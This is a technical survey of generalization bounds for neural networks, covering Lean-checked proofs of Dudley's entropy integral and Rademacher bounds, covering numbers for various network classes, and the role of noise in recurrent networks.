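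StatsMLlib, a Lean library for probability and statistics, has a version with a weaker condition that covers some classes of functions with jumps. It requires the class to be pointwise separable, meaning that every function in it is the pointwise limit of functions from one fixed countable subclass. The threshold functions that equal 1 when x ≤ t and 0 otherwise satisfy this condition, because as rational points approach t from above, their threshold functions converge to the one at t for every x.

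### One-sided and absolute-value complexity

Two of the theorems in Sonoda and colleagues' paper cannot be combined directly. Their deviation bound controls the largest absolute gap using the complexity with absolute values, E sup |(1/m)·Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ)|, but their Dudley bound is for the complexity without absolute values, which can be smaller.

The absolute-value complexity of a class G is the one-sided complexity of the class containing G and the negatives of its members. Adding the negatives at most doubles the covering number, which raises the metric entropy by at most ln 2. For ramp losses shifted to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, this adds at most 12·√(ln 2)/(2√m) to Dudley's bound, or about 0.05 with m = 10,000 examples.

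It is better to avoid absolute values and apply the one-sided deviation bound twice, once in each direction. Changing the sign of every function leaves the one-sided complexity the same, because the random signs are symmetric. Each direction gets a failure probability of δ/2, which raises the confidence term from 0.0122 to 0.0136 when δ = 0.05 and there are 10,000 examples. The guarantee for ERM needs the uniform bound in only one direction, so it avoids this increase.

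The library now includes a Dudley bound for the absolute-value complexity and a theorem connecting it to the deviation bound, according to auto-res' *Lean Formalization of Generalization Bounds via Rademacher Complexity and Dudley's Entropy Integral*, the project's own description of the code. Reservoir's *FoML* (2026), the library's page in the index of Lean packages, dates the build to 24 September 2026.

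### A more general Dudley theorem

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, prove Dudley's theorem for sub-Gaussian processes. Such a process is a family of random variables X_t, indexed by the points t of a space with a distance d, in which differences between nearby points are rarely large. Precisely, there is a σ > 0 such that, for all s, t and λ,

E exp( λ(X_s − X_t) ) ≤ exp( λ²σ²·d(s, t)²/2 ).

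For an index set of diameter at most D that has a finite cover at every radius, the theorem is

E sup X_t ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫ √( ln N(ν) ) dν, with ν from 0 to D.

The random sums in the ramp-loss proof are a special case. For X_g = (1/m)·Σ σᵢ g(zᵢ), the inequality cosh(t) ≤ exp(t²/2) shows that the sums satisfy the condition with σ = 1/√m and the averaged distance d₂. This gives a Rademacher bound with a constant of about 17 instead of 12.

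This theorem has no cutoff, so it assumes that the integral is finite. An entropy bound of 1/ν², as in many norm-based bounds, does not by itself guarantee this. But on a fixed sample the loss vectors lie in an m-dimensional cube, so the entropy is also at most of order m·ln(1/ν) at small radii. Using this second bound below radius 1/√m makes the integral finite and of order ln m. StatsMLlib also has a version of the theorem with a cutoff.

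Zhang and colleagues build the chain recursively, a technique from earlier textbooks, by choosing each coarser approximation as the point nearest to the finer one instead of to the original function. This shortens each link from 3α_j to 2α_j. It also cuts the number of links at each level from N(α_j)² to N(α_j), because the finer end of a link now determines the coarser end. Massart's lemma then bounds each level by 2√2·α_j·√(ln N(α_j)/m) instead of 6α_j·√(ln N(α_j)/m), and Dudley's constant falls from 12 to 4√2, or about 5.7. So the constant of 10 in Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari's paper is valid after all, at least when the members of the cover belong to the class. In the worked example for a network with w weights, the full integral now requires about 5.0 × 10⁴ examples per weight instead of 2.3 × 10⁵, which is still six times the requirement with a single radius.

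Their own constant is larger because they define covers differently. Their covers may include points outside the set, but the chain needs points inside it. Replacing each outside point with a point of the set from the same ball doubles the radius. Mathlib's *Covering numbers*, part of Lean's main mathematical library, defines both kinds. When the centres must lie inside the set, a subset can need a larger cover than the whole set. For example, at radius 1, the single point 0 covers {−1, 0, 1}, but {−1, 1} needs both of its points. Anyone who combines theorems from two libraries has to check which definition each one uses.

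### Side conditions, false statements and the work involved

Zhang and colleagues write that textbook statements of Dudley's theorem often omit integrability conditions or leave the constant unspecified. The Lean version requires, among other things, that X_t is continuous in t and that exp(λ(X_s − X_t)) has a finite expected value. Their regression theorems also require, for instance, that certain suprema are integrable and that a certain set of functions is not empty.

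These conditions matter in Lean partly because Lean sets the integral of a non-integrable function to 0, so an inequality without an integrability condition may be about that default value. Zhang and colleagues similarly set the metric entropy to 0 where the covering number is infinite, and assuming finite covers excludes that case.

For the ramp loss, the missing conditions cause no problems. For a fixed sample, there are only 2^m sign patterns and the losses are bounded, so every expected value over the signs is a finite average. X_g is linear in the loss vector and therefore continuous. The only side condition that needs a nontrivial proof is that the largest gap is a measurable function of the sample.

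The project has about 30,000 lines of Lean and took about 500 hours of supervised work with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers planned the proofs, and the agent wrote most of the code. They estimate that the agent proved about 15% of the results on its own, 30% from a sketch and 40% from a full proof in ordinary language. The remaining 15% needed human intervention.

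Three of the statements the agent tried to prove were false, though they had passed several rounds of its own checks. One assumed a bound on the ratio N(ε)/N(2ε), which doesn't follow from the existence of finite covers. For example, in a space of a thousand points, each 1.5ε from all the others, one point is a cover at radius 2ε, but a cover at radius ε needs all thousand. The agent kept leaving gaps in these proofs and proposing larger rewrites until the researchers found counterexamples. Lean did not accept any of the false statements as theorems, but it could not show that the statements were the problem.

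Zhang and colleagues criticise the earlier Lean work for bounding the gap over the whole class, which gives loose rates. They consider only functions close to the true one and prove that the squared error in linear regression falls like 1/m with m examples. Their criticism matters less for the ramp loss, because Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari argue that norm-bounded classes have no rate faster than 1/√m in general when the loss has corners. The regression theorem also bounds the error only at the training inputs, so it gives no guarantee for new ones.

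### The links that remain

| Step of the ramp-loss proof | Checked in Lean | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Covering number of the outputs | Balls of weight vectors, ℓ1 hulls, one-parameter classes | Neural networks |
| From outputs to ramp losses | Covers under Lipschitz maps, contraction for finite classes | A lemma for the ramp loss |
| Symmetrisation | Yes | – |
| Dudley's bound with a cutoff | Yes | – |
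| Concentration of the largest gap | Yes | – |
| Excess risk of ERM, exact or approximate | Yes | – |
| Solving for m | – | Needs the covering number |

Mathlib contains the general fact behind the transfer lemma. If C covers a set S at radius ν and f is a K-Lipschitz map, then f(C) covers f(S) at radius Kν. The lemma for ramp losses needs only two short additions, the Lipschitz constant 1/γ and the maximum over samples.

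The paper by Sonoda and colleagues left contraction to future work. The auto-res library now has it for finite classes, and an extension to broader classes is planned. The pen-and-paper proof of this extension takes only a few lines. For each of the 2^m sign patterns, choose a function whose sum Σ σᵢ φᵢ(f(xᵢ)) is within t of the supremum. The chosen functions form a finite class, and applying contraction to it gives the result for the full class with an error of at most t, which can be as small as we like. FormalSLT, a separate library by Robert Sneiderman, also lists a contraction theorem.

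The one-parameter classes in auto-res' library include the functions x → ax with a between 0 and 1, so the checked theorems already give a deviation bound for this toy class under the ramp loss. None of the libraries lists covering numbers for networks, but auto-res plans to include networks with bounded weights. The Reservoir notes for FormalSLT 0.1 listed a continuous Dudley theorem and a generalisation theorem for neural networks as missing. Version 0.4.0 has continuous entropy-integral bounds but still lists no theorem on networks.

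Existing results supply much of a simple covering bound for networks with bounded weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a ball of radius R in w dimensions has a cover of at most (1 + 2R/ε)^w points at radius ε. If a network's outputs are Lipschitz in its weights with constant Λ, a Mathlib lemma turns this into a cover of the outputs at radius Λε. For a given network design, one must still prove that Λ is finite and determine how large it is. This approach does not work for the recurrent sigmoid networks with unbounded weights that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani study, because no single ball contains all the possible weights.

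Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for linear functions whose absolute weights sum to at most R. With d suitably normalised inputs, the entropy at radius ε is at most ⌈R²/ε²⌉·ln(2d + 1). For R = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 1,000, this bound is 760, compared with 3,045 from the bound for a ball in 1,000 dimensions. The proof uses an argument due to Bernard Maurey, which represents each function as an average of a few randomly chosen pieces. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use the same argument to cover a single layer of a deep network.

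### What a checked proof guarantees

A checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the assumptions as written. The reader still has to judge whether the definitions are the intended ones. Lean would accept Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani's misprinted definition of agnostic PAC learning, along with a proof that every class is learnable under it, but would reject the faulty line in the derivation of the constant 10.

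The assumptions also have to hold for the data and the network at hand. Lean cannot establish that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. A bound that passes the check may also be loose. The version of the theorem that requires 2.8 million examples per weight and the one that requires 8,000 could both pass.

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a computer-checked theorem about training, a step the ramp-loss proof leaves out. For a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer and a smooth bounded activation function, gradient descent in continuous time makes the squared training error fall exponentially, with high probability over the initial weights. With labels ±1, once the sum of squared errors is below 1/4, every training margin is above 1/2. The training ramp loss at γ = 0.5 is then 0, so the network minimises it exactly.

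The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix built from the training inputs is at least some λ₀ > 0. Zhu estimates λ₀ numerically for some examples, but does not prove in Lean that it is positive for any particular distribution of initial weights. The version Zhu first submitted for review also assumed a central part of the argument, a bound on how far each hidden unit moves during training, but the current version proves this bound.

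For 16 training inputs in eight dimensions, the required width is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units. A network that wide has more than 10¹⁶ trainable weights, so a covering bound that needs thousands of examples per weight gives no guarantee for it.

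## Covering numbers of particular network classes, and the sample sizes they give

Only the first step of the ramp-loss proof, which bounds the covering number of the network's outputs, depends on the network's design. Counting the weights gives a metric entropy that grows slowly as the radius ν shrinks but is proportional to the number of weights. Limiting the size of the weights can remove the dependence on their number, but the entropy is then of order 1/ν².

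### Covering the weights

Take a network with d inputs, h hidden units and one output, f(x) = u·σ(Wx). It has w = h(d + 1) weights and no bias terms. The activation σ acts on each unit separately, has Lipschitz constant 1 and satisfies σ(0) = 0, as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) does. Suppose that inputs have length at most b, that u has length at most U, and that the Frobenius norm of W, the root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most V. For two settings of the weights,

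u·σ(Wx) − u′·σ(W′x) = u·(σ(Wx) − σ(W′x)) + (u − u′)·σ(W′x).

The first term on the right is at most bU·‖W − W′‖ in absolute value, and the second is at most bV·‖u − u′‖. So if we cover the matrices W at radius ν/(2bU) and the vectors u at radius ν/(2bV), every network in the class is within ν, at every input, of a network whose weights come from the two covers.

The size of these covers follows from a volume argument, which Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, write out in full. Place as many points as possible in a ball of radius R in r dimensions, keeping them at least t apart. Every point of the ball is then within t of one of them, because otherwise there would be room for another. The balls of radius t/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius R + t/2. Volumes grow with the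 r-th power of the radius, so there are at most (1 + 2R/t)^r points. Both covers have 2R/t = 4bUV/ν, and therefore

ln N_U(ν, F, m) ≤ w · ln(1 + 4bUV/ν).

The bound does not depend on m, so the sample size can be found without iteration. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, b = U = 1, V = 3 and γ = 0.5, the one-radius argument requires about 8,700 examples per weight, or 690 million for the 78,500 weights, to make twice the complexity of the ramp losses at most 0.05. Tripling V raises this by only about 11%, because the bound depends on the norms logarithmically.

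In a network with L layers, changing one weight matrix by Δ changes the output by at most b·‖Δ‖ times the product of the other matrices' spectral norms, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The logarithm in the entropy therefore contains the logarithm of that product, which is proportional to L if the layers have similar norms. This is why *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) puts the tightest parameter-counting bounds at a sample size of order wL, not w.

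A network with d inputs, L layers, hidden layers of width W and one output has (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1 parameters, including biases (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, 2026). With 784 inputs, five layers and width 1,000, it has 3.8 million parameters. At 8,700 examples per parameter, it would need 33 billion examples, before any allowance for depth.

### Covers from the pseudo-dimension

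The volume argument fails if the weights are unbounded, but the pseudo-dimension still gives covers. A class shatters a set of inputs x₁, …, x_k if there are thresholds t₁, …, t_k such that, for each of the 2^k subsets of the inputs, some function in the class exceeds tᵢ at exactly the inputs xᵢ in that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The slope functions x → ax have pseudo-dimension 1. For two positive inputs, if a slope a gives ax₁ > t₁ and ax₂ ≤ t₂, then a slope that does the reverse would have to be both smaller and larger than a, so the class cannot shatter the two inputs.

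For values in [0, 1], David Haussler's bound on the covering number in the mean absolute distance is e(D + 1)(2e/ν)^D, where D is the pseudo-dimension. To use it here, clip the outputs to the interval from −γ to γ and rescale that interval to [0, 1]. Clipping does not raise the pseudo-dimension, and the ramp loss ignores it. The entropy of the ramp losses is then at most

2D · ln(4.7/ν) + ln(D + 1) + 1.

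The margin γ no longer appears, as expected for classes that contain every multiple of each function. For the same accuracy as before, the one-radius argument requires about 15,000 examples per unit of pseudo-dimension.

For ReLU networks with L layers, Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian proved in 2019 that D is at most of order wL·ln w. The two routes therefore give similar sample sizes, but only the weight cover needs limits on the norms. For sigmoid units, the known upper bounds on D are much larger. Anthony and Bartlett's textbook gives one of order (wk)² for a network with k units, or about 6 × 10¹³ for the network with 78,500 weights.

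### Covering one layer through its norms

Bartlett and colleagues cover a whole layer at once. Consider a layer with d inputs and h units, and let a be a limit on the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. Let β be the root mean square length of the m inputs to the layer. Measure distance between two versions of the layer by the root mean square, over the sample, of the Euclidean distance between their output vectors. Then

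ln N(ν) ≤ ⌈a²β²/ν²⌉ · ln(2dh).

The number of weights appears only in the logarithm. The proof uses Maurey's sampling argument, as follows.

1. Break the layer's output on the sample into pieces. Each piece consists of one input coordinate, feeding one unit, rescaled to root mean square 1. Its coefficient is the weight times the root mean square βᵢ of that coordinate. The squares of the βᵢ add up to β², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the coefficients for one unit add up, in absolute value, to at most β times the length of its weight vector. Over all units they add up to at most aβ.

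2. The layer's output is therefore a weighted average of pieces of size aβ with plus or minus signs. If the coefficients add up to less than aβ, pairs of pieces with opposite signs make up the difference.

3. Draw k pieces at random, using the weights of this average as probabilities, and take their plain average. Its expected value is the layer's output, and its expected squared distance from that output is at most a²β²/k.

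4. Some draw does at least as well as the average draw. With k = ⌈a²β²/ν²⌉, there are therefore k pieces whose average lies within ν of the output.

5. There are 2dh signed pieces, so there are at most (2dh)^k such averages, and together they form the cover.

Whether the sampling bound on the entropy is smaller than the weight-cover bound depends on the radius ν. For example, suppose there are 784 inputs, β = 1, and 100 units whose weight vectors have lengths of at most 1 that sum to at most 9. The squared lengths then also sum to at most 9, so the Frobenius norm is at most 3. At ν = 0.1, the sampling bound is about 97,000 and the weight-cover bound is 322,000. At ν = 0.01, the sampling bound is 9.7 million and the weight-cover bound is 502,000.

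### Composing the layers

We can cover a deep network one layer at a time, starting with the first layer's outputs. We apply the activation to each member of that cover, then cover the outputs the second layer can produce from it, and so on. Each member of one layer's cover needs its own cover at the next layer, so the cover sizes multiply and their logarithms, the entropies, add.

Let sᵢ limit the spectral norm of layer i, let P be the product of all the sᵢ, and let W be the largest width, counting the input dimension. An approximation error made at layer i grows by at most a factor s_{i+1}···s_L on its way to the output. The inputs to layer i have root mean square length at most β·s₁···s_{i−1}, because σ(0) = 0. If layer i uses up a share θᵢ of the total radius ν, the entropy it contributes is at most

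(β²P²/ν²) · (aᵢ/sᵢ)² / θᵢ² · ln(2W²).

It remains to choose shares that add up to 1. The sum of the contributions is smallest when θᵢ is proportional to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), which gives

ln N_U(ν, F, m) ≤ β²P²T³·ln(2W²)/ν², where T = Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3).

The exponent 2/3 in the theorem comes from dividing the radius optimally. If all L layers have the same ratio a/s, then T³ = L³(a/s)², so the entropy grows with the cube of the depth as well as with P².

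An older proof, in Anthony and Bartlett's book, covers the weights unit by unit, so the number of parameters multiplies the entropy. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this factor by covering only the outputs on the sample. They also let aᵢ measure the distance of the weights from a reference matrix Mᵢ, chosen before seeing the data, instead of from zero. This works because the output of a layer is Mᵢ times its input plus (Aᵢ − Mᵢ) times its input, and for a given input the first term only shifts the cover. The identity matrix is a sensible reference for residual networks, whose layers make small changes to their inputs.

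The proof does not fully justify the printed constants. The induction assumes that the members of each cover belong to the class, so that the limits on the next layer's inputs apply to them. But the averages from the sampling argument may fall outside the class. For example, an average of k copies of a single piece can correspond to a weight vector much longer than the class allows. Replacing each average with a nearby member of the class fixes this. It doubles the radius and so multiplies the entropy by four, but the order of the bound stays the same. The numerical values below use the printed constants.

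### The margin bound and its logarithm

With k classes the margin changes by at most twice the distance between score vectors, so the ramp losses have entropy at most Q/ν², where Q = 4β²P²T³·ln(2W²)/γ². For a single output the factor 4 disappears. Dudley's bound with cutoff α is then

4α + (12/√m) · ∫ √Q/ν dν = 4α + 12·√(Q/m) · ln(1/α), with ν from α to 1.

The logarithm appears because every scale contributes equally when the entropy is of order 1/ν². Bartlett and colleagues set α = 1/m, which turns ln(1/α) into ln m. After rounding up the constants, they obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

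error rate ≤ R̂(f) + 8/m + 72·β·P·T^(3/2)·ln(2W)·ln m/(γ√m) + 3·√( ln(2/δ)/(2m) ),

where R̂ is the training ramp loss. (Here too, ln(2/δ) replaces the printed ln(1/δ).) A union bound over a grid, like the one for choosing the margin after training, then allows norms measured on the trained network in place of limits fixed in advance.

Both logarithms in the third term are larger than necessary. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss lowers the upper limit of the integral from 1 to 1/2. With the best cutoff, 3·√(Q/m), ln m then becomes 1 + ln(√m/(6√Q)), which is less than half as large for any Q above 1. Rounding also turned 48·√(ln(2W²)) into 72·ln(2W), which at width 1,000 raises the value from 183 to 547.

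Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar bound in 2017 by a different method, comparing the network with randomly perturbed copies of itself. Bartlett and colleagues show that Neyshabur's bound follows from their own and is never smaller than it, apart from factors of ln W.

If the network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has both spectral norms at most 1 and hidden weight vectors of total length at most 9, the theorem applies with T = 9^(2/3) + 1 = 5.3, since a single output unit has a/s = 1. With γ = 0.5, β = 1, the upper limit 1/2 and the best cutoff, the norm bound requires about 110 billion examples, compared with 690 million for the weight cover. If the hidden layer grows while its norms stay the same, the norm bound changes only through ln W and becomes smaller than the weight-cover bound at about 23,000 hidden units.

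For a network this shallow, bounding the Rademacher complexity directly works better than using covers. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) does this for one hidden layer and activations such as ReLU. For a 1-Lipschitz loss, its complexity term is 2bUV/√m. With the ramp at γ = 0.5, the term becomes 12/√m, which falls to 0.05 at about 58,000 examples.

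The direct argument works less well for deep networks. In 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir proved a bound that gives a sample size of order L times the product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms, where L is the number of layers. Ledent and colleagues point out that a matrix of rank r whose nonzero singular values all equal 1 has spectral norm 1 but squared Frobenius norm r, so if every layer has such a matrix, the product is r^L.

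### Low rank

A matrix of rank r with h rows and d columns is a product of an h × r and an r × d matrix, so about r(h + d) numbers determine it. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10, that is 20,000 numbers instead of a million. Trained matrices are rarely of exactly low rank, but many of their singular values σᵢ can be small. Ledent and colleagues measure this with the Schatten quasi-norm, defined by

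‖A‖_p^p = Σ σᵢ^p.

The sum of the pth powers of a matrix A's singular values, ‖A‖_p^p, approaches the rank of A as p approaches 0, and equals the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. Deep networks are expected to have small values of this sum because of a result on networks without activations. If L matrices have product A, the smallest possible sum of their squared Frobenius norms is L·‖A‖_p^p with p = 2/L. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared Frobenius norms, so it limits approximate rank more closely the deeper the network is.

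The cover for one layer combines the two kinds of bound. Suppose ‖A‖_p ≤ M and the inputs have length at most 1.

1. Split A at a threshold τ into a part with the singular values above τ and a part with the rest.

2. At most (M/τ)^p singular values exceed τ, so the first part has low rank. Counting its parameters gives an entropy of order (h + d)·(M/τ)^p.

3. The second part has squared Frobenius norm at most τ²·min(h, d). A norm-based cover has entropy of order τ²·min(h, d)/ν².

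4. Choosing τ = M^(p/(p+2))·ν^(2/(p+2)) makes the two comparable, and the total is of order (h + d)·(M/ν)^(2p/(p+2)), up to logarithms.

The exponent of 1/ν is between 0 and 1, so Dudley's integral converges at zero and the borderline ln m factor of the spectral-norm bound does not arise. However, the entropy has a factor of the width h + d regardless of the norms.

The p that gives the smallest entropy depends on the radius ν. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, ignoring constants and logarithms, the entropy at ν = 0.1 is about 26,000 for p = 2, 36,000 for p = 1 and 2 million for p = 0. At ν = 0.001 it is about 2.6 million, 770,000 and 2 million, in the same order.

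For deep networks, Ledent and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all choices of p at once, with a separate value for each layer, so one can optimise these values after training. With p = 0 in every layer, a network of width W and depth L needs a sample size of order WrL², where r is the rank of the weight matrices, compared with W²L² from parameter counting. For p above 0, the sample size is also multiplied by the product of the spectral norms raised to the power 2p/(p + 2), which is at most 1, compared with a power of 2 in the spectral-norm bound. A variant of the theorem replaces part of this product with the largest activations on the training set, which are usually much smaller.

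The result doesn't contain the earlier ones as special cases. At p = 2 it still depends on the width and does not reduce to the bound by Bartlett and colleagues. For a single layer with ±1 weights and no low-rank structure, it gives the same order as parameter counting.

### Convolutions, path norms and attention

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at many positions. It is equivalent to a fully connected layer with a large, mostly zero matrix, but applying the spectral-norm bound to that matrix counts each filter once per position. For a single 3 × 3 filter at 1,024 positions, a is 1,024 times the filter's Euclidean norm, while the spectral norm s is at most 3 times that norm. The ratio a/s is therefore at least 341, compared with 1 for a single fully connected unit.

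Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead cover the filters, again under the ramp loss. In their complexity measure, a fully connected layer with matrix A contributes the square of its number of weights times ‖A‖/s, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. For a convolutional layer, they use the square of the number of filter weights, the norm of the filters and a factor of √(number of positions). The full matrix's Frobenius norm is larger than the filters' norm by the same factor, so the measure is smaller only because there are fewer weights to count. With 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 64 on a 32 × 32 grid, the count falls from 4.3 billion matrix entries to 36,864 filter weights. The measure still grows with the square of the number of weights, so it lacks the main advantage of norm bounds.

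For one convolutional layer followed by averaging over positions, Behboodi and Cesa remove the dependence on the number of positions g. Writing out the convolution multiplies the Frobenius norm by √g, and averaging divides the output layer's norm by √g, so the two effects cancel. Their direct argument does not work when the network takes the maximum over positions instead of the average, so they return to covering numbers for that case and get a bound that depends on the number of channels and on ln g. They believe this dependence is an artefact of the proof.

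*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) uses a different norm. For ReLU, it studies classes in which the absolute values of the weights into each hidden unit after the first layer sum to at most 1, as do those of the output weights, with no limit on width. Each layer then takes weighted averages of the previous layer's functions, up to sign, so no product of norms builds up. The paper's upper bounds on the metric entropy grow only mildly with depth in many cases. With one input variable and ReLU, extra depth enlarges the class by at most a constant factor, so the entropy does not depend on depth.

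The limit on absolute sums is strict for wide layers. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries ±1/32 and orthogonal rows has spectral norm 1, but the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to 32. Rescaling ten such layers to fit the class would shrink the network's output and margins by a factor of 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

Transformers complicate the layer-by-layer induction, which requires each layer to be Lipschitz in its inputs. Attention multiplies functions of its inputs together, so it is Lipschitz only on inputs of bounded size. The bound therefore needs a limit on the activations at every attention layer. Ledent and colleagues point to recent work with both norm-based and parameter-counting bounds for transformers. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) is another example.

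### A finite cover that is too large to use

A finite metric entropy that does not depend on the network's size is not enough for a useful guarantee. Magen and Shamir study functions x → f(Wx), where f is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant Λ that may combine the coordinates of Wx in any way. The inputs have length at most 1, and W is within Frobenius distance B of a fixed matrix W₀.

First let W₀ = 0. The squares of the singular values of W add up to at most B², so at most B²/ν² of them exceed ν. Dropping the others changes Wx by at most ν. What remains is a Λ-Lipschitz function of r = B²/ν² variables, and the proof covers all such functions by listing rounded values on a grid of (1 + 8ΛB/ν)^r points. The entropy is proportional to the number of grid points, so it is exponential in 1/ν². Dudley's bound gives a sample size of the same form,

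m ≥ (ΛB/ε)^(cΛ²B²/ε²), for some constant c.

The dimensions of W do not appear in the bound, so the class is learnable at any width. But with Λ = B = 1 and ν = 0.1, there are 100 variables and the grid has 81¹⁰⁰ points, or about 10¹⁹¹. Better covers would not help much, because Magen and Shamir prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The same theorem applies to deep networks with any 1-Lipschitz activations that map zero to zero. If f is everything after the first weight matrix and Λ is the product of the later spectral norms, the resulting sample size requires no limit on the width, the depth or the sum of row lengths in any layer. The spectral-norm bound requires a limit on those sums, but its sample size is polynomial.

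When W₀ is not zero, no sample size independent of the dimensions guarantees uniform convergence, even if W₀ has a very small spectral norm. In the construction that shows this, W₀ records which of m inputs the network has received, a small change to W records the labels of all m, and f looks up the right label. The class can therefore fit every labelling for any m. With a convex Λ-Lipschitz loss, stochastic gradient descent still learns such classes from Λ²B²/ε² examples, which is 100 for Λ = B = 1 and ε = 0.1. No argument based on uniform convergence can show this.

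The difficulty arises because f can mix the coordinates freely. For networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation applied to each unit separately, Magen and Shamir prove that a sample size of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, suffices for any W₀ of bounded spectral norm. This sample size depends on the norms but not on the width.

### The bounds side by side

The last two columns of the table give sample sizes for ten weight matrices at ε = 0.1 and β = γ = 1. Each matrix is 1,000 × 1,000 and has rank 10, with rows of equal length. The nonzero singular values are all 1 in one column and all 2 in the other. All entries omit constants and logarithms, except for one factor L in the parameter-counting and rank-sparse rates, which stands for the logarithm of P.

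| Bound | Limits on the weights | Sample size | Singular values 1 | Singular values 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight cover | Norms, through a logarithm | W²L²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Pseudo-dimension, ReLU | None | W²L²/ε² | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Spectral-norm cover (Bartlett and colleagues) | Spectral norms, sums of row lengths | P²T³/ε² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Product of Frobenius norms, no cover | Frobenius norms | L·Π‖Aᵢ‖²/ε² | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ |
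| Rank-sparse cover, p = 0 (Ledent and colleagues) | Rank, and norms through a logarithm | WrL²/ε² | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| General Lipschitz f (Magen and Shamir), c = 1 | Frobenius norm of the first layer, spectral norms of the others | (ΛB/ε)^(Λ²B²/ε²) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10^(5 × 10⁹) |

Doubling every singular value multiplies the spectral-norm entry by 4¹⁰, or about a million, although the ratios aᵢ/sᵢ stay the same. A larger margin can offset this increase. Doubling the weights of a ReLU network with no biases multiplies its outputs, and therefore its margins, by 2¹⁰, and at γ = 2¹⁰ the entry is again 10⁹.

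The ranking of the bounds also depends on the rank of the weight matrices. If the matrices have full rank and all their singular values equal 1, T³ is L³W², so the spectral-norm entry rises to 10¹¹ and exceeds the weight cover's 10¹⁰. The rank-sparse entry rises to 10¹⁰, the same as for parameter counting.

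## Noisy recurrent networks: the full proof with a matching lower bound

A recurrent network applies the same block, a feedforward network with w weights, to each of T input vectors in turn. At each step, the block takes the input vector and the state, which is the vector it returned at the previous step, and returns a new state and a separate number. The state starts at zero, and the network's output is the separate number from the last step. The blocks here consist of layers of sigmoid units with values between −1/2 and 1/2, and the weights can be of any size.

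Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2023), in *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity*, prove that if every unit has a little Gaussian noise, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length T. Without noise, it grows at least in proportion to T.

### Why covers do not compose

Running a block for T steps composes it with itself, so the proof needs a cover of compositions h(f(x)). Suppose one cover contains an f̂ within ν of f on the sample, and another contains an ĥ within ν of h. Comparing ĥ(f̂(x)) with h(f(x)) also requires comparing h at the nearby points f(x) and f̂(x), and neither cover bounds that difference.

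In 2022, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani gave two examples in which the composition has no useful cover. One, mentioned earlier, applies y → 1/y to the functions x → ax, with a and x strictly between 0 and 1. Take any finite list of slopes, let a* be the smallest, and choose a slope a so small that 1/a > 1/a* + ν. Then 1/(ax) exceeds 1/(a*x) by more than ν at every input, and exceeds the values for the other slopes by even more. The composed class therefore has no finite cover at any radius ν, even on a single input, although five slopes cover the original class at radius 0.1.

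In the other example, F contains every function that moves its input by at most ν/2, with ν below 1, and H contains the threshold functions, which equal 1 when y ≥ t and 0 otherwise. The identity function alone covers F at radius ν, and H produces only m + 1 different lists of values on m inputs. If the m inputs lie between 0 and ν/2, a function in F can move each one up or down by ν/2 independently, and the threshold ν/4 separates those that moved up from those that moved down. The compositions therefore realise all 2^m patterns, so their Rademacher complexity is 1/2. A sigmoid unit with large weights is nearly a threshold function, so networks with unbounded weights can behave the same way.

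Covers do compose if f takes only finitely many values, because a fine enough cover then reproduces f exactly on the sample. They also compose if the functions h are Lipschitz, as in the layer-by-layer covers for networks with bounded norms. But as Fathollah Pour (2022) notes in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes of Functions*, the Lipschitz constant of a sigmoid layer depends on the size of its weights. Stacking a layer with unbounded weights on another class can therefore make the capacity uncontrollable, even when the layer and the class each have small covering numbers.

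### Total variation distance

The remedy is to add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the output of f before h receives it. Outputs are then random variables, and the covers measure the distance between two of them by total variation:

d_TV(X, Y) = sup |P(X ∈ B) − P(Y ∈ B)|, over all events B.

The distance lies between 0 and 1. Two different fixed numbers are at distance 1 however close they are, because some event contains one and not the other. But if X and Y are a and b plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, their distance is at most |a − b|/(2σ). For a = 0.30, b = 0.31 and σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.05.

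The data-processing inequality says that no function can increase this distance:

d_TV(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ d_TV(X, Y).

The inequality holds because h(X) lies in B exactly when X lies in the set of points that h sends into B, so every event about h(X) is also an event about X. The function h may be arbitrarily steep or discontinuous. If h is random, the inequality follows by averaging over its randomness.

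Errors in a composition therefore add. If f̂ is within ν₁ of f and ĥ is within ν₂ of h, the triangle inequality through h(f̂(x)) gives

d_TV(h(f(x)), ĥ(f̂(x))) ≤ ν₁ + ν₂.

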